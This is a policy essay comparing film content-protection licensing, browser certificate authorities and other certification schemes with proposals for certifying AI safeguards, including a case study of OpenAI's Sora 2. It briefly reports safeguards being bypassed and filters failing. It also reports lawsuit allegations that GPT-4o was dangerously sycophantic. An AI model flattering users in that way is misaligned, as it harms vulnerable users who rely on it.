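A small company that makes a $40,000 profit on a batch of weak televisions would owe $1 million, 25 times what it earned. A large company that makes $60 million on four million weak televisions would owe $8 million, or $2 a set, and keep most of its profit. The limits therefore deter small manufacturers far more than the ones whose mistakes would affect the most homes.

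Losing the licence would hurt a large manufacturer more. DCP LLC can end the licence if the manufacturer does not correct a material breach within 30 days of written notice. The manufacturer must then stop using HDCP at once, without the 90 days that some other departing licensees get to sell their stock. Under the HDCP 2 addendum, DCP LLC can also end the licence after a third material breach, even if the manufacturer corrected the first two.

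Eligible studios can enforce the contract against a manufacturer without waiting for DCP LLC to act, because the contract makes them third-party beneficiaries. They can ask a court to stop the manufacture and sale of a product that materially breaks the rules, or to stop the disclosure of secret keys, but they generally cannot claim damages under the contract. A studio must notify and consult DCP LLC before it sues, but DCP LLC cannot block the lawsuit. Other studios then have 30 days to join the case or lose the right to sue over the same breach, so the manufacturer does not face successive lawsuits. The loser pays the winner's reasonable legal costs, up to $1 million.

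AACS has the same 30-day rule, in terms reproduced by Law Insider, and gives third-party rights to both studios and device makers.

But contracts can be slow to enforce. In 2004, the association that licenses DVD protection sued Kaleidescape, a licensee whose home servers copied DVDs to a hard drive. Kaleidescape kept the copies encrypted and argued that its licence allowed them. The trial judge ruled for the company in 2007 because he found that one of the technical documents was not part of the contract. An appeals court disagreed in 2009, a second trial ended in an injunction against the company in 2012, and the parties settled in 2014.

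### When a licensor can revoke a device

Revocation is quicker, but HDCP's licence allows it only in narrow circumstances. DCP LLC can revoke a device's identity if someone has copied its keys into another device, if the keys have leaked or been stolen, or if a court, the US National Security Agency or another competent authority requires it. DCP LLC cannot revoke a whole line of televisions for a weak design or for the manufacturer's breach of contract.

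This restriction protects people who bought a television in good faith. If DCP LLC could revoke every set with a design flaw, many households might be unable to play protected films because of an engineer's mistake. But the restriction also makes revocation, the strongest remedy, unavailable for the design flaws that the robustness rules are meant to prevent. DCP LLC has to wait until someone exploits a flaw and exposes particular keys.

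A manufacturer gets at least 15 business days' notice of a proposed revocation and can object under oath. The dispute then goes to a single arbitrator in Portland, Oregon, and those who want the revocation must prove their case. The process takes about four months if everyone uses all the time allowed. A court can permit an earlier revocation if waiting would cause substantial and imminent harm.

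If the arbitrator finds that such an early revocation was unjustified, DCP LLC must either reverse it or pay up to $25 per device. But its total liability cannot exceed one year's fee of $15,000, so a manufacturer with 100,000 affected televisions would get at most 15 cents for each.

The revocation must also reach the other devices. DCP LLC sends an updated revocation list to the studios, which distribute it with their films, so a player that never receives a new film never receives the updated list. The licences for the player's other protection systems, rather than the HDCP 2 specification, determine what the player must do when it finds a revoked television.

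DTCP2 similarly requires notice to the manufacturer before a revocation, but DTLA can shorten the notice period if it thinks the circumstances justify this (Law Insider, *Notice of Revocation*). A manufacturer can also request revocation of one of its own certificates by giving the facts in a sworn statement (Law Insider, *Request for Revocation*). This would be useful after a theft from a factory.

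Companies that supply HDCP 2 components with keys inside must keep records of every recipient for three years, so that leaked keys can be traced. DCP LLC's *Licensing* lists separate agreements for component makers and resellers. A component maker on the lighter licence cannot buy keys or build finished products.

### How well the protection held

DVD protection failed in 1999, about three years after the first players went on sale. A licensed company had not hidden the key in its player software well enough, and programmers extracted it. This was a failure of robustness in a single product, and the licensor could in principle have left that company's key off future discs. But people soon showed that the encryption was weak enough to work out the keys of other licensed players. Revoking one key would have achieved little, and nobody could change the discs already sold.

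The designers of Blu-ray's protection, AACS, learned from this and made revocation much more practical. Its first serious test came within months, after attackers began recovering keys in December 2006 with the help of software players for personal computers. In April 2007, AACS LA withdrew the affected players' keys, and customers had to install an update to play new films. By late May, attackers had published a key for the new discs, and reports that they had broken the new protection appeared about a week before those discs went on sale. The revocation made the software companies repair their players, but it protected the new films for almost no time.

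HDCP had a deeper flaw, which no certifier could have found by testing a television. In the first version, every device had a public identity v, a list of 40 ones and zeros, and a set of 40 secret numbers k. DCP LLC calculated the secret numbers from a master table M that only it was supposed to know:

k = Mv

Because this formula is linear, each device's secret numbers yield 40 equations about the table. In 2001, the computer scientist Scott Crosby and colleagues showed that an attacker with the secret numbers from 40 suitably different devices could solve for the whole table in seconds. Even if each device were hard to break, an attacker would need to break only 40 out of millions.

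Someone published the master table in September 2010, and Intel confirmed that it was genuine. Anyone could then calculate keys for an identity that DCP LLC had never issued. Revocation could not stop this, because an attacker whose identity was revoked could invent another. HDCP 2 replaced the formula with certificates that DCP LLC signs, so an attacker can no longer create a valid identity by combining other devices' secrets.

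Stricter rules did not keep 4K video off piracy sites for long. A 4K copy of a Netflix episode was circulating by August 2015, less than two years after MovieLabs published its specification.

A pirate needs to break only one device to make a film widely available. Suppose ten million households own certified players, and each has an independent one-in-a-million chance of producing a clean copy of a film. The chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^10,000,000, or more than 99.99%. Everyone else can download that copy and play it on a device without any protection. "The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution," a 2002 paper by four Microsoft employees, made a similar argument and predicted that copy protection would not stop this kind of sharing.

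Pirates may not need a certified device. Simon Byers, Lorrie Cranor and colleagues searched for 312 popular films on file-sharing networks in 2003 and found copies of 183. They examined 285 copies and concluded that industry insiders had probably leaked 77% of them. Of the films already out on DVD, only 5% had first appeared online after the DVD's release, so even perfectly secure DVD players would have prevented few of the leaks in that sample. The share of insider leaks may be much lower today, because pirates now take many copies from streaming services.

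The regimes have been better at controlling licensed manufacturers than at controlling attackers. Large electronics companies do not sell televisions with a button for copying protected films, although many customers would like one. Most people have neither the skill nor the patience to extract a key, and American spending on DVDs kept growing for years after their copy protection failed. A studio that mainly wants to stop its customers from casually copying films may therefore be satisfied with a device that experts can break.

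It is hard to tell how much money this has saved the studios, because they released no comparable films without protection. Music provides a rough comparison. The four largest record companies removed copy protection from their downloads at different times between 2007 and 2009. The economist Laurina Zhang used these differences to estimate that removing protection raised sales by about 10% on average. The freedom to move songs between devices may have increased sales more than extra copying reduced them. Films could be different, since most people watch a film once or twice but play a song many times.

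## Where incentives to protect content differ from incentives for safety

Film studios wanted robustness rules for electronics companies because they lost money when devices leaked films, and they could impose those rules because televisions are hard to sell without films. A customer whose address leaks from an online shop's AI assistant also suffers a loss, but she can't impose rules on the model's developer because she has nothing the developer needs.

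### Who bears the loss and what they can withhold

When an AI safeguard fails, the loss often falls on someone who has no contract with the developer, such as the customer of a shop that uses the model, or the victim of a fake video who may never have used the program that made it. The developer loses money only if victims sue, its customers leave or a regulator acts.

A studio has more bargaining power than a user or a bystander because it can refuse to supply its next film. An unhappy user can cancel a subscription, but a bystander has no subscription to cancel. Owning a copyright doesn't guarantee bargaining power. A photographer who sells prints online owns copyrights too, but no manufacturer would redesign a television to get her pictures.

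Even film studios do not get all the content protection they ask for. Copyright and Technology's *MovieLabs Releases Best Practices for Video Content Protection* calls the studios' requirements for 4K films a wish list from companies that will not pay for the technology. It expected manufacturers to treat the list as a maximum and bargain down, as makers of Blu-ray players had done when they refused some of the more expensive features. The resulting rules were a compromise between two sides that needed each other. AI developers, by contrast, mostly write their own safety frameworks, and the people at risk can influence them only through legislators.

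Pirated films are also easier to trace than most AI failures. The studio can find copies online, and a watermark can identify the device or user that leaked them. The output of some AI products is nearly as easy to trace. OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* (2026) states that its internal search tools could trace a video back to the Sora app with high accuracy, although a victim would have needed OpenAI's help to use them. But an address that a thief reads off a screen carries no watermark, and neither do instructions for making a poison.

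Losses are hard to price in both content protection and safety. The HDCP licence for video connections avoids the problem by fixing damages in advance. Governments also put prices on safety. The US Department of Transportation values preventing one death at more than $13 million, so 50 deaths, about the Illinois threshold for an AI catastrophe, would be a loss of over $650 million. The state's largest fine is a tiny fraction of that. Many safety losses can therefore be priced, but the people who would bear them have no part in writing the contracts. Other harms, such as the effect of fake news footage on an election, have no agreed price.

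### When compliance pays

A simple model shows how much these differences matter. Suppose a developer cares only about money and has to decide whether to meet a strict robustness standard for a year. It complies if

pF + qA > C

where p is the chance that an authority detects a breach and collects the penalty F, q is the chance that the developer loses access to some market, A is the profit it would lose with that access, and C is the cost of compliance. Assume that C is $20 million, for better filters, more testing and sales lost because the stricter filters refuse some legitimate requests. This figure is an illustration, not an estimate of any real developer's costs.

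Illinois General Assembly's *SB0315*, the state's law on frontier AI, caps F at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Even a developer that is certain to be caught saves $19 million by breaking the rule once. At the maximum penalty for each violation, it would take eight violations for the total to exceed $20 million. The law firm Fisher Phillips' *Strict AI safety rules coming to Illinois* quotes the state's attorney general, Kwame Raoul, as saying at the signing ceremony that "one could argue that $3 million is not enough". The developer may not have to break the law, since it can write an undemanding safety framework and comply with that.

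From January 2027, the Illinois law bars a large developer from deploying a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. The statement covers the company's owners, addresses and contacts, not its safeguards, and the specified penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year.

Now suppose that a cloud platform threatens to stop selling the developer's models for a year. Assume that the developer has revenue of $500 million, the level above which the Illinois audit rules apply. If 20% of that revenue comes through the platform and half of that share is profit, A is $50 million. For simplicity, assume also that the platform learns of any breach the state detects, so that p and q are equal.

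| Assumed situation | Expected loss from not complying | Does a $20 million standard pay? |
|---|---|---|
| First Illinois penalty, 50% chance of detection | $0.5 million | No |
| First Illinois penalty, certain detection | $1 million | No |
| Penalty and loss of the platform, 25% chance of detection | $12.75 million | No |
| Penalty and loss of the platform, 50% chance of detection | $25.5 million | Yes |
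| Platform accepts only certified models | $50 million | Yes |

Under the platform's threat, complying is the more profitable choice once the chance of detection exceeds about 39%. For a developer ten times as large, with the same shares and the same compliance cost, the threshold is only 4%. A fixed fine, by contrast, matters less to larger companies.

The last row of the table resembles content protection. A licensor that gives keys only to manufacturers that sign its licence does not need to catch those that refuse, but it still has to catch those that sign and then cheat. An AI platform would have the same problem with a developer that weakened its filter after certification.

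The exclusion also has to last long enough to make compliance worthwhile. If the platform takes the developer back after a month, the developer loses about $4 million in profit and does better to accept the ban than to comply, even if it is certain to be caught. With the Illinois penalty added, the ban would have to last more than four and a half months. A long ban would also cost the platform its share of the sales, so the developer may doubt that the platform would impose one.

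### Who could play the studios' part

Cloud providers can put the most pressure on AI developers, who need their computers and access to their business customers. If a system it hosts fails seriously, a provider could lose customers and perhaps be drawn into lawsuits. But Microsoft owns a large stake in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic, so a provider could lose more by banning a developer than it would from the failure.

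Several providers might also violate competition law if they agreed to exclude the same developer. The providers could avoid this as the studios do, by publishing a common standard and then deciding separately whether to require a certificate for it.

App stores can make an app unavailable on most new phones within a day. Apple reviews apps before listing them, and it requires those that publish users' content to filter objectionable material and offer a way to report it. But when an app causes harm, Apple and Google lose little beyond a commission and some goodwill. They also have no control over an assistant on a retailer's website.

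Public buyers suffer directly when a system fails. If a tax office's assistant leaks records, the office and the politicians responsible for it have to answer to the victims and to voters. US federal agencies already generally require the cloud services they use to be authorised under a programme called FedRAMP, usually after an independent assessor has tested the service's security controls. FedRAMP covers the protection of government data, not a model's resistance to jailbreaks, but agencies could require that too. Developers might respond by building a more robust version for the government and leaving the version for everyone else unchanged, much as Amazon and Microsoft run separate clouds for government customers.

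An insurer pays for failures, so it has a reason to be strict about common, moderate losses, but less reason to be strict about rare disasters. The only thing it can withhold is insurance, and a developer may decide to go without it. Its refusal would matter more if large customers bought only from insured developers.

Courts lose nothing when a safeguard fails and cannot demand a certificate before a product goes on sale, but they can act for people who have no contract with the developer. Illinois has limited this role by giving injured residents no new right to sue, although its law leaves their existing rights alone. The HDCP licence, by contrast, lets studios go to court themselves. The law firm Cooley adds that the findings of an Illinois audit could be used as evidence against the developer, which gives a developer that expects lawsuits a reason to prefer a superficial audit.

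Public buyers are probably the best candidates, because failures harm them and developers want their money. They would protect the rest of the public only if developers sold everyone the same safeguards.

### How OpenAI answered complaints about Sora 2

OpenAI's launch of Sora 2 on 30 September 2025 gives some idea of whether bargaining power matters. Sora 2 is a model that turns written descriptions into realistic short videos, and it launched with an app for sharing them. In *OpenAI's Sora 2 Will Not Recreate Your Copyrighted Character*, Jackson (2025) reported that day that copyright owners had to opt out if they did not want their characters in the videos.

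The policy lasted until 3 October, three days later, when OpenAI's chief executive, Altman, promised in *Sora update #1* to give copyright owners a share of the revenue and more control over their characters, including the power to forbid any use of them. The studios wanted more, and on 6 October the Motion Picture Association's *MPA Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recent Release of Sora 2* (2025) insisted that preventing infringement remained OpenAI's responsibility.

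Copyright owners could threaten OpenAI with lawsuits, and they could also offer it licences. Mark Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, said in CNBC's *AI Sam Altman and the Sora copyright gamble* (2025) that the company was exposing itself to "quite a lot of copyright lawsuits". Disney later agreed to let Sora users make videos with characters such as Mickey Mouse and to take a $1 billion stake in OpenAI, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Discontinues Support for Sora, Winds Down Disney Deal* (2026).

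Safety campaigners had much less to offer OpenAI or threaten it with. In November, the consumer group Public Citizen asked the company to withdraw Sora 2 altogether, including from its iPhone and Android apps, its website and Microsoft's cloud. The group's letter, *Urgent Demand for the Immediate Withdrawal of Sora 2 Video Generation Model* (2025), cites reports that researchers had got past the app's protection against impersonation within a day, that users had made fetish videos of real women, and that free tools could remove the watermarks in under four minutes. It also cites a test in which Sora 2 made convincing news-style videos for 16 of 20 false claims. Public Citizen sent copies to two congressional committees and the Federal Trade Commission, but not to Apple, Google or Microsoft, which could have removed the model themselves.

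OpenAI kept Sora running after Common Sense Media (2025), a group that advises parents, found that it posed "unacceptable risks to teens". Seven weeks after the launch, the campaign group Ekō reported in *OpenAI’s Sora 2 exposes teens to violent, racist, and harmful content* (2025) that its researchers had used teenagers' accounts to make 22 harmful videos, including some of drug use and school shootings. The videos show that the filters could fail, but not how often they did.

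So far, the case fits the theory that OpenAI listens to people who can withhold something, but other details fit it less well. On paper, ordinary people had better protection at launch than the studios did, because Sora was supposed to use a person's likeness only with consent. Altman described the new rule for characters as similar to the existing one for people. OpenAI's *Launching Sora responsibly* also promised limits on mature content for teenagers and barred adults from starting conversations with them.

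OpenAI also responded to criticism of abusive deepfakes. The Decoder's *OpenAI brings more control to Sora* describes new settings that let users, for example, keep their likeness out of political videos. Creative Bloq's *Did OpenAI really not see the Sora 2 copyright controversy coming* dates this change to 5 October, two days after Altman's promise to copyright owners, and reports that users quickly found ways around the new controls. Ekō concedes that OpenAI moved quickly to tighten moderation.

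Complaints about likeness are a fairer comparison, because the harm is similar whether or not the victim is famous. OpenAI stopped users from making videos of Martin Luther King Jr. after his daughter objected (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *OpenAI pauses AI-generated deepfakes of Martin Luther King Jr. on Sora 2*). By then, two large talent agencies had opted their clients out. On 20 October, OpenAI, the actor Bryan Cranston, the actors' union and the agencies jointly announced stronger safeguards. J.B. Branch, who wrote Public Citizen's letter, said this was "all well and good if you're famous" (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2025, *OpenAI accused of ‘consistent and dangerous pattern’ rushing product to market*).

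The women in the fetish videos got no joint announcement, which supports Branch's point. But the settings of 5 October were available to everyone and came before either agreement with famous people. The actors' bargaining power may also eventually help others. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens Sora 2 safeguards after Bryan Cranston's likeness appears without consent*, the parties to the October announcement support a federal bill that would ban unauthorised digital copies of anyone's voice or likeness.

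One case is not enough to show that bargaining power caused the difference. Blocking a well-known cartoon character is easier than recognising a humiliating video of a woman the filter has no record of, and copyright law may have been clearer than the law on the other harms. Copyright owners did not get everything they wanted either, and a Japanese trade association was still complaining a month after Altman's promise. Researchers could test the theory better by collecting complaints about many AI products and recording how hard each problem was to fix and what the complainant could withhold. If companies responded faster to powerful complainants even when the problems were equally hard to fix, the theory would be much better supported.

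Sora's closure is poor evidence for either side. OpenAI announced in March 2026 that it would close the app. A spokesperson cited the company's focus and growing demand for computing power, according to Engadget's *OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video generation app*. *OpenAI shuts down Sora video generator, civil society critiques lack of redress* (Field, 2026) adds that Sora seemed to use a lot of computing power without earning enough to justify it. Disney's deal ended at the same time.

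### What safety failures cost developers

Developers do face consequences for some safety failures, so the contrast with film studios can be overstated. In November 2025, plaintiffs in seven California lawsuits claimed that ChatGPT had driven seven people to suicide or harmful delusions. Four of the seven had died. Ortutay and O'Brien report that the plaintiffs alleged OpenAI released GPT-4o despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic, meaning too ready to agree with and flatter users.

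Lawsuits also give developers a financial incentive to improve safeguards. If better safeguards would eliminate a 5% chance of paying $400 million in damages, they are worth $20 million to the developer, even if no authority or platform requires them. However, these seven cases concern people who used ChatGPT themselves and whose conversations could serve as evidence. A stranger harmed by someone else's use of a model would find it much harder to show which model was involved.

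Developers also delay releases. In July 2025, OpenAI postponed a model whose weights it planned to publish, saying it needed more time for safety tests. It had a strong reason to be careful, since it could not recall the model after release.

The threat of losing a market has changed a developer's behavior at least once. At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy. OpenAI restored the service four weeks later with clearer privacy information, a form for objecting to the use of personal data in training, and an age check. It made these changes even though Italy was a small part of its market and the authority had not yet fined it. But the changes were probably cheap, so the episode does not show that the same threat would make a developer spend $20 million on robustness.

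Customers will switch to a competitor over weak safeguards only if they can tell which models have them, and most cannot. A reliable certificate would therefore increase market pressure on developers, even if it were voluntary.

### Keeping flaws secret

Content protection also relied on a law that would be a bad model for safety. Since 1998, the Digital Millennium Copyright Act has made it illegal in the United States, with some exceptions, to break the technical locks on copyrighted works or to sell tools for doing so. This helped studios by keeping DVD-copying programs out of ordinary shops. It also restricted people who had paid for their films, because someone who breaks a DVD's encryption to watch the film on a tablet may be acting illegally even if she never shares the copy.

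The risk of legal action under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act has also delayed the publication of security research. In 2001, the computer scientist Edward Felten and his colleagues withdrew a conference paper on flaws in the music industry's watermarks after the industry warned them in a letter that they could face legal action under the Act. They published it a few months later, after going to court. In 2005, Alex Halderman, then a graduate student at Princeton, found security holes in copy-protection software that Sony BMG's music CDs installed on buyers' computers. He delayed publication for several weeks while he consulted lawyers, and in that time the buyers did not know their computers were at risk.

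The Act has exceptions for encryption research and security testing, and regulators have since added a broader one for good-faith research. But a studio still gains if nobody learns how to break a player, especially when the manufacturer cannot repair the players already sold. The HDCP licence therefore requires manufacturers to pay for serious breaches of confidentiality.

Keeping a flaw secret is more dangerous when the people it could hurt might avoid the harm if they knew about it. A shop that knows its assistant leaks addresses can disconnect the customer database the same day, but it will leave the database connected if only the developer and a few thieves know. Keeping an attack private for a short time is still reasonable, because publishing a working jailbreak before the developer has repaired the filter would help criminals. A certifier could accept reports from outside researchers,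 give the developer a fixed number of days to make repairs, and then publish the flaw. The repair period could be short for hosted systems.

AI researchers face a different obstacle from the one Felten faced. In October 2024, the US Copyright Office declined to recommend a new exception to the ban on circumvention for research into the trustworthiness of AI systems. It concluded that the researchers' difficulties came mainly from companies' control of their own platforms, including the power to close accounts, rather than from the ban. A certification scheme could address this by requiring certified developers not to ban or sue people who test their systems in good faith and report what they find.

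The Illinois law pushes developers towards disclosure. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 72 hours, or notify an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. They also cannot use contracts or retaliation to stop certain employees from reporting violations of the law or substantial dangers from catastrophic risks. These employee protections do not cover an outside researcher who gets past a filter. They also do not cover an employee who reports only that a shop's assistant gives out addresses, unless the leak also involves a violation of the law.

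## Whether several authorities can enforce one standard

An online shop that fails one certifier's test can apply to another. If customers and insurers accept a certificate from any approved certifier, the shop needs to pass only one of the tests.

A shop can get a weak filter certified by applying to several certifiers, even if every certifier is careful. Suppose five certifiers each have an independent 20% chance of missing the filter's weakness. A shop that applies to all five has a 67% chance (1 − 0.8⁵) of getting at least one certificate. If its customers insisted on certificates from two particular certifiers, its chance of getting both would be 4% (0.2²). Certifiers could also tell one another about refusals, so that the second would know where the first had found a weakness.

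The same arithmetic applies to a whole market. Suppose 50 authorities each have an independent 1% chance a year of letting through a seriously wrong certificate. The chance that at least one does so is

1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.39

or about 39% a year. Over ten years it is more than 99%.

One bad authority can account for most of the risk. If 49 authorities each have a 0.1% chance of a serious error in a given year and a fiftieth has a 20% chance, the chance of at least one such error is 24%. Halving the error rate of the 49 careful authorities would lower this only to 22%, while removing the careless one would lower it to below 5%. These figures assume that errors are independent, which is unlikely, since certifiers that use the same list of attacks will miss the same weaknesses. Years with a serious error would then be rarer, but more authorities would tend to err in each.

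Removing an authority helps only if the people who relied on it stop accepting its certificates. The best-documented evidence comes from the web, where browser makers have removed several authorities since 2011.

### How a browser decides whom to trust

When a customer visits an online shop, her browser has to check that it has reached the shop and not an impostor. The site presents a digital certificate, in which a certificate authority vouches that a cryptographic key belongs to whoever controls the shop's web address. The browser checks the authority's signature, then the signature of any authority that vouches for that one, until it reaches a "root" certificate on a list built into the browser or operating system. If the chain does not lead to a listed root, or the certificate has expired, the browser shows a full-page warning.

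Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla, which makes Firefox, keep the main lists. Each contains more than a hundred roots, and most of the authorities behind them can issue a certificate for any address. A thief who wants to impersonate the shop can therefore attack the weakest authority, even if the shop bought its certificate from the most secure one. The shop can publish a record of the authorities it uses, and the others must then refuse requests for its address. But an attacker who controls an authority's computers can ignore that record.

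The web's certificate authorities follow common rules, which they and the browser makers vote on, and pay auditors to check their compliance every year. Many certifiers therefore apply one standard, and a few companies decide which certifiers to recognize.

### DigiNotar, Symantec and Entrust

In the summer of 2011, an intruder took over the systems of DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, and issued at least 531 false certificates. In July, DigiNotar discovered the break-in and revoked the false certificates it found, but did not tell the public. It had missed one that covered Google's websites, which someone used to intercept traffic from about 300,000 internet addresses, nearly all in Iran.

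An Iranian user exposed the attack on DigiNotar in late August, when he asked on a Google forum why his browser was showing a warning. The warning appeared because DigiNotar was not on Chrome's short built-in list of authorities that could vouch for Google's own sites. The major browser makers removed DigiNotar from their lists of trusted authorities within days, and it was bankrupt within a month. DigiNotar had passed its audits, yet the security company Fox-IT found outdated software on its public web servers and no antivirus protection on the servers it examined.

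The Dutch government had used DigiNotar for many of its websites. At the government's request, Microsoft released the update that removed DigiNotar a week later in the Netherlands than elsewhere, so that those sites would not suddenly stop working.

Symantec was much harder to remove because, in early 2015, it had issued more than 30% of the valid certificates on the web. Later that year, Google found that Symantec had issued certificates for Google's addresses without permission. In 2017, Google accused it of failing to supervise partner companies that had issued at least 30,000 certificates. Symantec replied that only 127 were faulty. Google phased out trust in Symantec's old certificates over more than a year, and Symantec sold the business to a competitor, DigiCert. Even then, Mozilla postponed the final step of removing its trust because more than 1% of the million most popular websites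 had not replaced their certificates.

In 2024, Google announced that Chrome would reject certificates that Entrust issued after a date that autumn. There was no known attack, but Google cited years of errors and broken promises to improve. Mozilla and Apple set similar dates. Websites could keep their existing Entrust certificates until they expired and then buy new ones from another authority.

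An AI certifier could be removed in either way. If it has sold passes, its existing certificates are worthless and buyers should reject them all at once. If it has merely become careless, buyers could reject only certificates issued after a cut-off date. This would give honest clients time to find another certifier, but some weak systems would stay certified for months.

### Public logs

After the DigiNotar attack, Google engineers designed Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs of the certificates that authorities issue. When an authority submits a certificate, the log returns a signed promise to include it. Since 2018, Chrome has rejected new certificates without promises from at least two logs.

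Each log is a Merkle tree, which makes tampering easy to detect. The operator runs every certificate through a function that produces a short fingerprint, then repeatedly combines the fingerprints in pairs until only one remains. A change to any old entry would change the final fingerprint, so anyone who had saved an earlier one could notice. The operator can prove that a certificate is in a log of a billion entries by supplying about 30 fingerprints, because 2³⁰ is roughly a billion.

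Logs helped to expose Symantec's errors, though they do not prevent such errors. Google knew which certificates it had ordered for its own addresses, so it could recognise the others in the log as unauthorised. In January 2017, an outside researcher found more suspicious Symantec certificates in the logs. This led to an investigation that ended with browsers removing Symantec from their lists.

A log of AI certificates could show which version of a shop's AI assistant a certifier had tested, when the certificate expired and how many applicants the certifier had refused. A certifier that never refused anyone would be easy to spot. The log would not show whether the assistant leaks addresses, so someone would still have to attack it to find out. A designating authority could use the log to choose which systems to retest.

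### Why the browser makers could enforce their decisions

Browsers, like set-top boxes, refuse certificates automatically, so customers don't need to have heard of a certificate authority such as DigiNotar. Browser warnings drive visitors away, so websites quickly leave an authority that browsers are about to reject. A handful of companies make nearly all the browsers people use, so two or three of them can ruin an authority by rejecting it.

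Browser makers can also refuse auditors. In 2016, Mozilla stopped accepting audits by Ernst & Young's Hong Kong office. That office had audited WoSign, a Chinese certificate authority that had backdated certificates to get around a security deadline.

This arrangement gives a lot of power to companies the public did not elect. Google runs its own certificate authority, so it competes with some of the companies it can remove. The Symantec case also suggests that an authority with many customers can expect more time before removal than a small one.

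Browsers have been less successful at withdrawing individual certificates. A browser can check whether an authority has revoked a certificate, but browsers have usually accepted the certificate if they got no answer, because otherwise a single broken server could block thousands of sites. An attacker who controls the connection can therefore keep using a revoked certificate by blocking the check. The industry has responded by shortening the period for which certificates are valid. The maximum fell from 398 days to 200 in March 2026 and will fall to 47 in March 2029. Websites can cope with more frequent renewals because software renews most certificates automatically.

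No team of experts could attack the shop's assistant from scratch every 47 days. An AI certifier could instead keep the full test result valid for a year and issue a short-lived statement each week that the certificate is still valid. After a leak, the certifier would stop issuing the statements, and anyone who required a current one would soon reject the assistant.

### One root for eight regimes

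Every authority on the browser lists must follow much the same rules. CPCM, the European system for protecting films in the home, was designed to let several licensing regimes with different rules share one technical system. ETSI describes a Root Authority that issues certificates to any number of certificate authorities and can serve up to eight regimes. Each regime's compliance body chooses at least one certificate authority, writes its own robustness rules and decides when to revoke a device.

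The shared root lets a television check that another device's certificate is genuine, but it does not make the two regimes equally strict. The compliance bodies must also agree to work together, and the film must carry permission for each regime that may handle it. A studio could permit two of the eight regimes for an expensive new film and all eight for an old one. If each regime had an independent 1% chance of a serious failure each year, the annual risk would be about 2% for the new film and almost 8% for the old one.

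Regimes can also have different roots. A device then needs to know both roots to check a certificate from the other side.

CPCM can also limit the damage when films pass to a weaker protection system. A compliance body can trust the other system for all content, subject to agreed rules, or only for films whose settings allow the transfer. For example, a system with broken encryption might receive standard-definition films but not high-definition ones. ETSI explains that this looser connection can isolate one system from breaches in another. However, if the compliance body withdraws all trust from a system, the decision binds only devices licensed from then on, and devices already licensed can keep sending films to it.

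A shop buying AI assistants could borrow the idea of conditional acceptance. It might accept a certificate from any approved certifier for an assistant that only answers questions about opening hours, but accept certificates from only two strict certifiers for an assistant connected to its customer database.

### Where governments stop accepting one another's certificates

Governments have tried something similar with Common Criteria, the standard for the security of computer products. More than 30 countries belong to the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement, under which a firewall certified in one member country does not need another certificate in the rest. A little over half the members issue certificates, and the others only accept them. Members periodically examine one another's certification bodies.

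Common Criteria has seven assurance levels. Higher levels require more detailed evidence and, toward the top, resistance to more capable attackers. Members of the arrangement once recognized each other's certificates up to the fourth level. Since they revised it in 2014, they have generally recognized certificates only up to the second, which requires resistance only to attackers with basic skill and resources. Recognition can still extend to the fourth level if the certificate follows a detailed profile that members have jointly approved for that type of product.

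The limit is low partly because basic tests are easier to repeat. At higher levels, the result depends more on the attackers' skill and on techniques that laboratories and governments prefer to keep secret, so a country has less reason to trust a foreign verdict. Members may also refuse recognition when national security is at stake.

Some European countries went further with smart cards. Their experts met regularly to share attack methods and agree on how to score them, and their governments agreed to accept one another's certificates even at the highest levels. An EU-wide scheme began to replace this agreement in 2025. Recognition at those levels therefore seems possible when a small group of experts shares confidential knowledge and studies a narrow class of product.

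For AI, authorities could start by recognising automated tests that another laboratory can rerun, such as those that use a named toolkit and a fixed budget. They have less reason to accept a certificate that depends on a foreign team's seven-hour attack unless they know how skilled that team is.

### C2PA's trust list

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) has built a system of this kind for photographs, videos and other media. Its members include Adobe, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. A camera or AI image generator that follows its standard attaches a signed record of how it made a picture, and a viewer's software can check the signature.

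C2PA opened its conformance programme in 2025. A company submits evidence about its product's security, and if C2PA is satisfied, the product goes on a public list and can get a signing certificate from an authority on C2PA's trust list. The higher of the programme's two assurance levels requires stronger protection for the signing keys. C2PA froze an older, provisional trust list at the start of 2026, so newcomers have to go through the programme.

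The trust list works like a browser's list of trusted root certificates, but failing the check has much weaker consequences. A browser blocks a website that has no valid certificate, while software that checks a picture's credentials must still display the picture if they are missing or invalid, because most pictures have none. A camera maker that loses its certificate can therefore keep selling cameras.

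In September 2025, a photographer showed that a Nikon camera could be made to sign a picture it had not taken. Nikon suspended its authentication service and revoked the certificates it had issued. The revocation protected people who checked signatures with up-to-date software, but not those who saw a picture on a website that had removed the picture's signed record.

### Removing a bad AI certifier

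California's Government Operations Agency will decide which auditors to designate as IVOs and will run the auditors' register. Under the text of SB 813 on GovBuddy, one possible ground for ending a designation is conduct that casts reasonable doubt on an auditor's integrity, objectivity or competence. The law does not specify what happens to the auditor's earlier work. A shop could still present an old audit in court after its auditor had lost the designation, though the customer's lawyers would surely raise that loss.

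The register has more force. According to CalMatters' digest of AB 1405, members of the public will be able to report misconduct, and auditors must show their registration number in advertisements. From 2029, an auditor that the agency has removed from the register may not sell covered audits in California. Losing a designation does not automatically remove an auditor from the register, so the agency would have to take each step separately.

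Under SB 813, the agency should also avoid duplicate work, where practicable, by letting auditors reuse reports prepared under similar rules elsewhere if those reports meet California's requirements. This is safer than automatic recognition because California can reject a report that does not meet them.

Illinois has no list of approved auditors, so an auditor that California had removed from its list could still audit a developer in Illinois if it met that state's general test of competence. The Illinois attorney general could argue that it did not, and the audit report would provide some evidence, because it must describe the auditor's methods and how it handles conflicts of interest (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026).

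The EU has the most complete arrangement. Notified bodies must tell one another which certificates they have refused, suspended or withdrawn, and a provider must declare that it has not made the same application to another body. If a member state does not deal with an incompetent body, the Commission can withdraw that body's designation. When one country restricts a dangerous system, the others must generally do the same unless a government or the Commission objects within three months.

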